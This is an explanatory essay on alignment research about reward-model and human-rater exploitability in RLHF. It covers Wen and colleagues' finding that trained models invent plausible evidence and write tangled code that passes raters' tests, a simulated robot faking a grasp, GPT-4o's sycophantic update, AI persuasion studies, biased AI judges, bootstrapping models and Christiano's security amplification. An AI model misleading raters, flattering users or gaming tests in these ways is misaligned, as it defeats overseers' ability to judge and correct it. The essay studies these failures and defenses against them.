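OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but learned to fool its raters instead. It put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The robot was trained with an early form of RLHF, in which raters compared pairs of short video clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used raters without special expertise, whose feedback covered less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model had to score the rest.

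The reward model seems to have worked as intended. Raters looking at a flat picture thought the hand had closed on the object, and the model predicted that they would approve. Almost all of the error was rater error, so more ratings of the same kind of clip would only have reinforced it. OpenAI solved the problem without replacing the raters or changing the learning algorithm. It added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth and made them harder to fool.

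How easily a rater can be exploited therefore depends partly on what the rater can see. For people who judge text, it similarly depends on their time, their knowledge and whether they can check a claim.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. They chose tasks with known right answers so they could check the raters' verdicts.

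In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on test cases they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

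Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a general reward model fitted to choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, they had noticed that raters mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts matched a rater's almost as well as another rater's did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between raters.

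Each model answered 250 questions before and after training, and the raters did not know which version they were judging. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose in all three cases.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
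| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the raters ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

Carelessness does not explain the increase. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The increase was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setup, making more mistakes after the model was trained. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters and an increase that barely met the usual standard for statistical significance.

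The raters' comments help explain what had changed. The untrained reading model also invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes nonsense, and the model could start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. The trained model invented plausible statistics and defended one answer throughout. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters who could not follow the logic relied on testing. One of its faulty programs passed every test the rater had written but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy for raters to find.

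Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Compared with the originally trained models, these gave more right answers, and raters accepted far fewer of their wrong ones. This suggests that the misleading behavior came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Why fooling people can do more harm

When a policy fools only the reward model, a person who sees the output can still recognize that it is bad and refuse to use it. This was true of the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 and the summaries that people came to dislike. Wen and colleagues argue that fooling people does more harm because a misled person no longer rejects the bad output. Developers usually notice a failing model by reading a few of its outputs, but outputs that mislead raters may also convince developers that the model has improved.

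This argument is a problem for the human-level bar. In the earlier medical example, the exact copy of the raters was less exploitable than the worst reward model. But a patient would ignore the nonsense the worst model preferred and might follow the polished wrong answer the copy preferred. A developer who improves a reward model until it errs only where the raters err has removed exactly the errors people would have caught.

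The argument assumes that someone reviews the output before it can do damage. When software acts on a model's output without review, an obvious error can be as harmful as a subtle one.

Wen and colleagues also point out that people are harder for the policy to mislead than the reward model is. The policy is trained on the reward model's scores, not the raters' reactions, so a trick has to work first on the reward model and then on people. The more closely a reward model copies its raters, the more of these tricks will presumably work on the raters too.

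### A policy that could not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not check which answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded convincing.

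The policy had little more information. The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, and when Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore hardly become more accurate, so it could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. When they reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

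They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both networks the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy's accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

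The programming setup had similar but milder faults. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programmers.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because raters with little time cannot check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work it draws on had other sources of information.

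The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading. It weakens the measurements of people much less, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat those. Experienced readers with three minutes per question accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a policy that had learned little except how to sound convincing. This result is little evidence of how often such policies arise, but it suggests that being no more exploitable than human raters is a low standard when raters work under these conditions.

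### An update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. A related failure occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

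The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

The checks before release also depended heavily on how people reacted. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, whose job was to spend considerable time with each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

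The users and the experts judged the same model and came to different conclusions. Someone who clicks a button just after reading an answer knows whether it was pleasant, but not yet whether the advice was good. A reward model that predicted those clicks perfectly would have favored the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), its first statement about the update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

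OpenAI published no figures on how much the new signal contributed, so we cannot determine from this case how exploitable its users were. The case does show that people's approval can lead a developer to release a model that it would reject after a few days of wider use.

### How far a conversation can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat about a non-political topic.

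The human persuaders had reason to try hard, since the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After losing to the AI, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool before trying again. The tool let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

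| Human persuaders | Shift in participants' agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

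In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over a neutral chat, while canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

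Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Someone who changes their mind about a policy may have good reasons, and there may be no right answer, so persuading them differs from getting a wrong answer past a rater. The accuracy results are more directly relevant, because a reward model trained on these participants' judgments would get little training signal to favor true claims over false ones. The AI systems were also only prompted, not trained on the participants' reactions. A system trained on people's verdicts might have found even more effective messages.

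### The same answers before people and AI judges

To compare exploitability directly, researchers would have to show people and networks the same misleading answers under the same conditions. Several recent experiments do part of this with AI judges, which are language models that grade answers following instructions in a prompt. An AI judge has not necessarily learned from human ratings of answers, so its mistakes are only indirect evidence about reward models.

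In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how answers looked without changing what they claimed, then had seven AI judges score them from 1 to 10. The judge they studied most closely, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the original answers an average of 5.84. A note saying that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered this average to 4.28. Attributing the answer to a disliked kind of author, such as an extremist, lowered it to 4.90, and a statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised it to 6.61.

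Xu and colleagues had six graduate students compare 500 pairs of original and altered answers to check that the rewriting had not damaged them, and the students found no significant loss of quality. This is weak evidence that people resist changes that sway the Llama judge. Because the test was only meant to check the rewriting, it covered only changes in wordiness and tone, which moved the judge's average by at most 0.6 points. The students also saw both versions side by side and could easily notice that the content was the same, while the judge scored one answer at a time. They never judged answers with the notes about other reviewers, which had the largest effect on the judge and could well influence people too.

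In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), two doctoral students checked pairs of answers after an AI system had added a biasing feature. They found that the originally better answer was still better in 96–97% of the pairs. However, they also had to say whether the feature was present, so they knew what kind of trick to look for, a warning that ordinary raters don't get.

*BiasScope* (2026) reports much higher error rates for AI judges. On a test of 1,178 pairs with added biases, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and the most robust model did so 20.4% of the time. Human annotators had checked the pairs and settled their disagreements by discussion. These rates cannot be compared with a human error rate, because the annotators' consensus helped define which answers counted as right. The researchers had also kept only pairs that an AI judge had got wrong twice, so the test was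 bound to produce high error rates for AI judges.

People did less well in *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), where they compared a language model's ordinary answers with answers that researchers had provoked it into giving. Annotators identified the provoked answer as more manipulative in 72% of their ratings. They agreed with one another in only 59% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance if each picked the provoked answer 72% of the time. Their majority verdicts matched an AI judge's on 84% of the questions without a tie, compared with 77% expected by chance.

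A difference between human and AI verdicts does not by itself show which is wrong. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that some differences may come from human biases, and that a developer who wants to match human preferences would have to adjust the AI judge toward the human verdicts even in those cases.

These experiments make it likely that AI judges are misled by some superficial cues that attentive people would ignore. They do not show how much more exploitable the AI judges are, because none of them measures the error rates of both AI judges and people under equal conditions. In the first three, the people could compare versions side by side, knew what to look for, or could discuss their verdicts. Raters who produce training data often have none of these advantages.

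### Better conditions for raters

Raters' accuracy may depend heavily on how much time they have. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, the official answers came from panels of three to five people without a time limit, so the experiment measures how far hurried people fall short of unhurried ones. Time may not explain the whole difference, because the panels had no persuasive model arguing for the wrong side. But a rater with an hour could at least have read the passage and looked for the quotations that the model had invented. Unlimited time also protected people in one of the earlier vision experiments.

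Knowledge also helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Some of OpenAI's experts sensed a problem that its users had missed. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues started with 45 raters and removed those who were too inaccurate, especially if they blindly agreed with the model. A developer who skipped this screening would have collected worse verdicts.

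Tools make some tricks fail, as the white lines did for the robot. The programmers, who could run their own tests, accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs after training, while the readers accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The policy also exploited the tests by learning to write programs that passed simple ones, so the raters' main tool made them more confident in faulty code. Tools that involve other AI systems, such as debate and task decomposition, also depend on those systems being reliable.

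A developer can also restrict the policy instead of helping the rater. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages removed its advantage over expert persuaders. A length cap might therefore keep raters from being swamped with claims, but it would also remove useful detail from honest answers.

Finally, raters can wait before judging a response. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If participants had rated the AI by how far it changed their views in the long run, its score would have been about a seventh of the original. But they may have forgotten the arguments, so the decline does not show that they discovered any errors. Long delays are also impractical when developers want to update a model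 every few weeks or hours.

"As robust as the raters" therefore describes a fixed level of robustness only when someone specifies the raters' working conditions, along with the attacker's search and access. On the same passages, a reward model could be harder to fool than a reader with three minutes but easier to fool than a panel with no time limit. Because the human-level bar would be easiest to meet by comparing the reward model with rushed raters, a developer who claims to have met it would need to report who the raters were, how long they had, what they could check and how hard anyone had tried to mislead them.

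## Statistical models that outperform the judges they imitate

Even a rater with unlimited time may give the same answer a 7 one day and a 5 the next. A model that predicts the rater's scores from the content of the answers tends to leave out this inconsistency, because the content doesn't predict it. The model's scores may then be more accurate than the rater's. Psychologists documented this effect decades before anyone trained a reward model. They fit a simple formula to an expert's judgments and then use the formula in the expert's place, a method they call bootstrapping.

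### Twenty-nine clinicians and their formulas

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalyzed judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had studied the results of 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives 11 scores per patient. The clinicians rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Roughly half the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis.

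Goldberg fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to each clinician's ratings. He chose the weights that best reproduced those ratings and did not use the actual diagnoses, just as fitting a reward model does not use an answer's true worth.

He then compared the clinicians' and the models' ratings with the diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, and the typical model's had 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they imitated, and the other four trailed by at most 0.01. Goldberg also fitted each model to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, and the model was still more accurate than its clinician in 72% of these comparisons.

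The improvement is real but small. The best clinician scored 0.39, well above the typical model, and a linear formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. The models therefore captured only a little of the questionnaire information that the clinicians had failed to use.

### What the formula drops

An equation from this line of research shows where the improvement comes from. It splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

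accuracy of the judge = G·L·S + C·√(1 − L²)·√(1 − S²)

accuracy of the model = G·L

L is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula. G measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with that best one. S measures how consistently the judge follows their own formula. C measures how much of the judge's departure from their formula is real insight, such as noticing that two scores mean something different together.

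Replacing the judge with the model sets S to 1, which adds G·L·(1 − S) to the accuracy but removes the whole term with C. For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was 0.68, L was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Perfect consistency therefore raised accuracy by about 0.07, and the lost insight lowered it by about 0.05. The net gain accounts for most of the difference between the clinician's 0.28 and the model's 0.31. The clinicians did know things that their formulas missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than this knowledge raised it.

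The model did worse than the judgments it imitated when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical model of a single clinician, and a model fitted to it reached only 0.33. Averaging had already canceled out most individual lapses, so S was 0.89 and perfect consistency added less than 0.04 to accuracy, while the lost insight still subtracted about 0.05.

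Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information and give it the wrong weight, a model of the judges will give it the wrong weight too.

### How often the models win

Later researchers found the same advantage in many other tasks. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64, though the models' figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the equation above and not from tests on new cases. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

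The models' advantage was larger when the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, and smaller when the judges had to work out the relevant facts instead of receiving them as numbers. Rating an AI system's answer is more like the second situation, because a rater has to notice that a citation looks invented or that an argument skips a step before deciding how much it matters.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which judges received feedback on their accuracy, because judges outside the laboratory rarely do. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. Their advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts includes zero. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the models and the forecasters were equally accurate. The effect is therefore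 probably larger for a developer who hires inexperienced raters than for one who hires specialists.

### Random weights

If bootstrapping works because it extracts the judge's expertise, the judge's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this on five data sets. For each set, Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each weight so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They also tried weighting every piece of information equally.

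| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

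The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better in every case. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already used the success of random weights to question the usual explanation. People seem to contribute by choosing what to look at and knowing whether higher or lower values are better. Almost any formula that adds up this information consistently will beat them.

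Bootstrapping is weaker evidence for reward models than it first appears, because much of the improvement came from the rigid form of the model, which the researchers had chosen. A linear formula cannot represent most of a judge's odd habits, so it leaves out some of the judge's consistent errors as well as the occasional ones. A large neural network can represent those habits, and reproducing them improves its fit. A developer could restrict a reward model's inputs or how it combines them, but the model would then lose some of the raters' insight, as the models of the bankers and clinicians in these studies did whenever C was above zero.

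### Chess players and noisy labels

Neural networks can outperform the people they imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on transcripts of chess games to predict the players' next moves. The network sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They also proved that low-temperature sampling, in which the network rarely picks anything but its most likely option, can make this possible.

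Suppose 60% of players find the right move in a position, and the rest split evenly among four mistakes. A network that picks moves in those proportions plays the right one 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises that figure to 90%, and a temperature of 0.25 raises it to 99.7%. The players' mistakes are scattered, so the network can avoid them by doing what most players do.

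But if 60% of the players fall into the same trap and 40% find the right move, the network at a temperature of 0.25 falls into the trap 84% of the time, so it plays this position worse than a typical player.

Image classification networks can similarly learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

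*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes simulated raters, built from language models, that let researchers test training methods without paying people to judge AI answers. The simulated rater used for evaluation agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of comparisons, while another person agreed with that majority on 66%.

The two figures are almost equal, but the errors behind them could be very different in kind. Suppose each person independently picks the generally preferred answer 74% of the time on every pair. One person then agrees with the majority of three others 66% of the time, while a judge that always picked the generally preferred answer would agree 83% of the time. A model at 65% would be making many mistakes that most people do not make. Alternatively, suppose people are unanimous on roughly a third of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. One person again agrees with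 the majority about 66% of the time, but no judge could do better. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

The simulated raters used for training agreed with people less often because their developers had randomly flipped some of their labels. *AlpacaFarm* argues that this did not make them less faithful, since random flips favor neither answer. However, the policies seemed to overoptimize with the flips alone, and they did so most when the labels also came from 13 different simulated annotators. Without either source of variability, the simulation failed to reproduce important features of training on human feedback.

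A likely explanation is that a reward model with limited data cannot average out all of the noise, so some of it remains as imitation error. In linear regression, if the judge's lapses have variance r² and the model has p adjustable numbers fitted to N judgments, the lapses add an average squared error of about r²·p/N to its predictions for cases like those it was fitted to. Goldberg's models had 12 adjustable numbers, the 11 weights and a constant. With 86 patients, a tenth of his data, about 14% of the lapses' variance remained, so most of the inconsistency was removed. A reward model can have billions of adjustable numbers, and there is no equally simple rule for how many comparisons are enough.

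### Noise and bias under search

The experiments so far concern accuracy, but a small calculation can extend the argument to exploitability. Suppose a search finds 1,000 equally good outputs. A rater's score for each output contains two independent errors that follow bell curves. The first is a bias that all raters share, with a standard deviation b of 0.5 points. The second is the rater's own error, which differs between raters and has a standard deviation r of 1.0 points. In the earlier notation, the shared bias is H − V, and a rater's score is H plus the rater's own error.

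The variances of independent errors add, so one rater's total error has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the rater overrates the top-scoring output by about 3.62 points on average. A reward model that had learned H exactly would have only the shared bias, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and would overrate its own top choice by about 1.62 points.

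This is consistent with the earlier result that a perfect copy is exactly as exploitable as its raters, because H is the raters' average verdict. The copy is as exploitable as that average, which is less exploitable than any individual rater.

An actual reward model also has imitation error. If that error is independent of the shared bias and has a standard deviation of m, then

exploitability = k(n) × √(b² + m²),

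where k(n) is the average height of the best of n draws: 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. With m = 0.8, the model overrates its top choice among 1,000 outputs by 3.06 points, still less than the rater does. The formula for one rater is the same except that r replaces m. If both judges face an equal search, k(n) and b are the same for both, so the model is less exploitable than one rater exactly when m is smaller than r. Imitation can therefore reduce exploitability below that of a single rater, even if the model learned from nothing but human verdicts.

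| Judge | Total error (standard deviation) | Overrating among 1,000 outputs | Overrating among 1,000,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1.12 | 3.62 | 5.44 |
| Average of two raters | 0.87 | 2.81 | 4.21 |
| Average of nine raters | 0.60 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Model with imitation error of 0.8 | 0.94 | 3.06 | 4.59 |
| Model that matches H exactly | 0.50 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

In practice, the model scores more outputs than a rater does. When it scores a million, the model with an imitation error of 0.8 overrates its top choice by 4.59 points, compared with 3.62 for a rater who scores a thousand. To match that rater, the model would need an imitation error below about 0.55.

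A model can also beat one rater more easily than a panel. Averaging the scores of k raters divides their own errors by √k, so a model beats the panel only if m is smaller than r/√k. In this example, the average of just two raters beats the model with an error of 0.8. Goldberg's panel of 29 also beat the typical model, but he noted that a panel is very inefficient because every member has to judge every case. He suggested fitting a model to the panel's average when using the full panel is too expensive. In his data, such a model had an accuracy of 0.33, slightly below the panel's but above the typical clinician's 0.28.

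### Errors that stay put

The calculation treats the rater's own error and the model's imitation error alike, but scoring an output again can reduce only the rater's error. If that error is temporary, the output with the highest score among 1,000 probably won because the rater was in a generous mood when reading it. When the rater scores it again on another day, the average overrating falls from 3.62 points to 0.72, which is the part due to shared bias. A reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so its average overrating stays at 3.06 points. If the rater's error instead reflects a lasting personal taste, rereading doesn't help, but a colleague with different tastes could still catch the mistake.

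A search also can't exploit a rater's temporary lapses, because when an output scores well only because the rater was tired, similar outputs won't score well for the same reason. It can exploit a reward model's blind spots. The calculation assumes that outputs are drawn at random rather than found by a search, so it makes the reward model look safer than it is.

The bell curve is an even more favorable assumption. Suppose a reward model predicts H with an ordinary imitation error of only 0.1, except that it overrates one output in 10,000 by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by more than that. The standard deviation of this model's imitation error is 0.22, far below the rater's 1.0, so it seems to meet the condition easily. Among 1,000 outputs, it overrates its top choice by about 3.4 points on average, a little less than one rater does. Among a million,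 about a hundred outputs get the extra 20 points, and the model overrates its top choice by about 21 points, compared with 5.4 for the rater. A low average imitation error therefore guarantees an advantage only if large errors are as rare as they would be under a bell curve.

One of the few apparent failures of bootstrapping also involved extreme values. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and linear models of their judgments were right about 72%. Goldberg found that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they imitated. The officers' judgments hadn't changed, so the result depended on how the models handled unusual numbers. This matters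 for reward models because training a policy for a high score is a way of searching for unusual inputs.

None of the bootstrapping studies included such a search. The patients did not rewrite their questionnaires thousands of times to look as healthy as possible, and the firms did not adjust their accounts to score well on a particular formula. The chess network shows only that imitation can produce a stronger player, and strength did not protect KataGo from its adversary.

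Even without an attacker, a statistical model can be more accurate than people on average and still make mistakes that people would catch. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor tried an earlier formula of Goldberg's for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis, which had outperformed clinicians. The hospital stopped using it because it made obvious errors. This may have been a bad decision for ordinary patients, since the clinicians made more errors overall, but it would be a sensible precaution if someone were choosing cases to trigger the formula's errors.

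### Blind spots that averaging keeps

Even if a developer removed all individual inconsistency and imitation error, the shared bias would remain. In the calculation, this bias accounts for all 2.43 points by which the exact model overrates its top choice among a million outputs. Adding raters would bring a panel's overrating closer to this figure but never below it. Yudkowsky bases his argument against learning from human feedback on these systematic errors.

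The real shared bias is hard to measure, because raters can agree on a mistake as well as on a correct verdict. Researchers can measure it only on tasks with known answers, where it may be much larger than the 0.5 assumed here. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, for example, individual readers accepted about 65% of the wrong answers from the policy trained with a reward model for that task.

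Majority voting can make raters' errors more common. Suppose that every wrong answer has the same 65% chance of convincing a rater, and that nine raters vote independently. The majority would accept about 83% of the wrong answers. With more raters, that share would approach 100%, and a reward model that had learned to predict the majority's verdict perfectly would accept nearly every wrong answer too.

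## A proposal to remove the vulnerabilities that come from humans

When nine raters vote on a persuasive answer, each reads all of it, so an argument that fools one of them can fool most of them. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed dividing the answer among the members of a group, so that each handles only a small piece. The group might then correctly judge an answer that would have fooled any one member. He called the underlying problem security amplification. His proposal is the fullest attempt so far to build a judge that is less exploitable than the people it learned from.

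### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano starts from much the same worry as Yudkowsky, that a system that searches hard for approval will probably find inputs on which human judgment goes badly wrong. Judgment might fail because of trickery, threats, faults in the interface or the sheer strangeness of the input.

He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly. The task is to use a system A to build a system A⁺ for which bad inputs are much harder to find. He calls A a policy, but it can equally be a judge. A⁺ can be far slower than A. If A answers in a second, A⁺ may take a day.

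Each step should multiply the difficulty of an attack rather than add to it. The judge in an earlier example had to be 2,000 times harder to fool than the rater it copied. The developer needs 11 steps to get there if each one doubles the difficulty, but 1,999 if each one only adds the original difficulty again.

The method also needs a judge that is already fairly secure, because it is unlikely to work if random inputs often make the judge fail. Christiano thought people would qualify, since other people cannot reliably exploit them. But that depends on their working conditions, and the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment probably would not.

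A developer first trains a model to imitate a person, and the model inherits the person's vulnerabilities. Many copies of the model then work together in a slow, careful procedure that is harder to fool than a single copy. The developer trains a new, faster model to imitate the group's answers, then repeats the procedure with copies of that model. Christiano hoped that the result could serve as the reward function for an extensive search, a use in which a plain copy of the raters fails.

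*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a later form of the cycle, in which a person answers questions with help from a model M. The developer trains M to imitate their joint answers, then repeats this with the improved M. With unlimited data and an unlimited network, M's answers would approach those of an endless tree of people consulting one another.

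### Judging an input that nobody reads whole

Christiano suggested meta-execution as the group procedure. The copies exchange short messages that can contain pointers, which are labels for material the recipient has not opened. Suppose someone asks whether a long answer gives sound medical advice. The first copy sees only "Is the advice in [1] right for the patient in [2]?" It can open a pointer, send a question about it to a fresh copy, or reply. It might ask one copy what treatment [1] recommends and another what illnesses the patient in [2] has, then pass both replies unopened to a third copy, which checks whether they conflict.

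An attacker controls only the original input. The other copies also affect what a given copy reads, because they rephrase the input and try not to pass on anything that could mislead another copy. Christiano hoped this would make an attack take much more work. He tried the idea on three imagined vulnerabilities, but warned that he could not show convincingly that it would fix any of them.

The simplest vulnerability is a magic phrase. Suppose a judge fails whenever it reads "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a copy of the judge could receive the sentence as a list of pointers to words, with a different copy reading each word. Together they could work out that the sentence denies that someone is doing something, without any of them reading the phrase. The attacker might still try to make a copy write the phrase while reasoning, but the copies can vary their wording at random, which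 makes any unusual phrase hard to force. Nobody has to know which phrase is dangerous, which is essential because an attacker may know of weaknesses that the defenders have not discovered. However, if the dangerous phrase is as common as "one more", the copies will keep producing it by accident, and the method probably can't help.

Splitting sentences into words doesn't protect against an unreasonably compelling argument, one that would persuade the judge whether or not its conclusion was true, because somebody eventually has to evaluate the argument. Christiano would have the copies ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and then look at an outline of the steps they had accepted. If the argument wrongly convinces them, they may have misjudged a single step, which they can split further, or the outline, in which case they can examine an outline of how they evaluated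 it.

The third vulnerability is a broken intuition. A person may answer a question intuitively within twenty seconds without being able to say where the answer came from, so the group has no steps to inspect. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally. The group can ask about many random variants of the case, look for reasons to distrust intuition on that subject, and treat the reaction as only one piece of evidence. Asking about variants works like averaging several raters. It removes errors that depend on the wording, but not errors caused by the subject itself.

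### An argument that convinces at every level

An attacker might find an argument that persuades the judge, whose outline also persuades the judge, and so on however often the judge steps back. Christiano calls such an argument a fixed point. If one exists, further rounds cannot make an attack harder to find than the fixed point is.

He was unsure whether to count it as a vulnerability. He struggled to construct a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and an argument that survives so much scrutiny seems to convince the judge for reasons the judge endorses.

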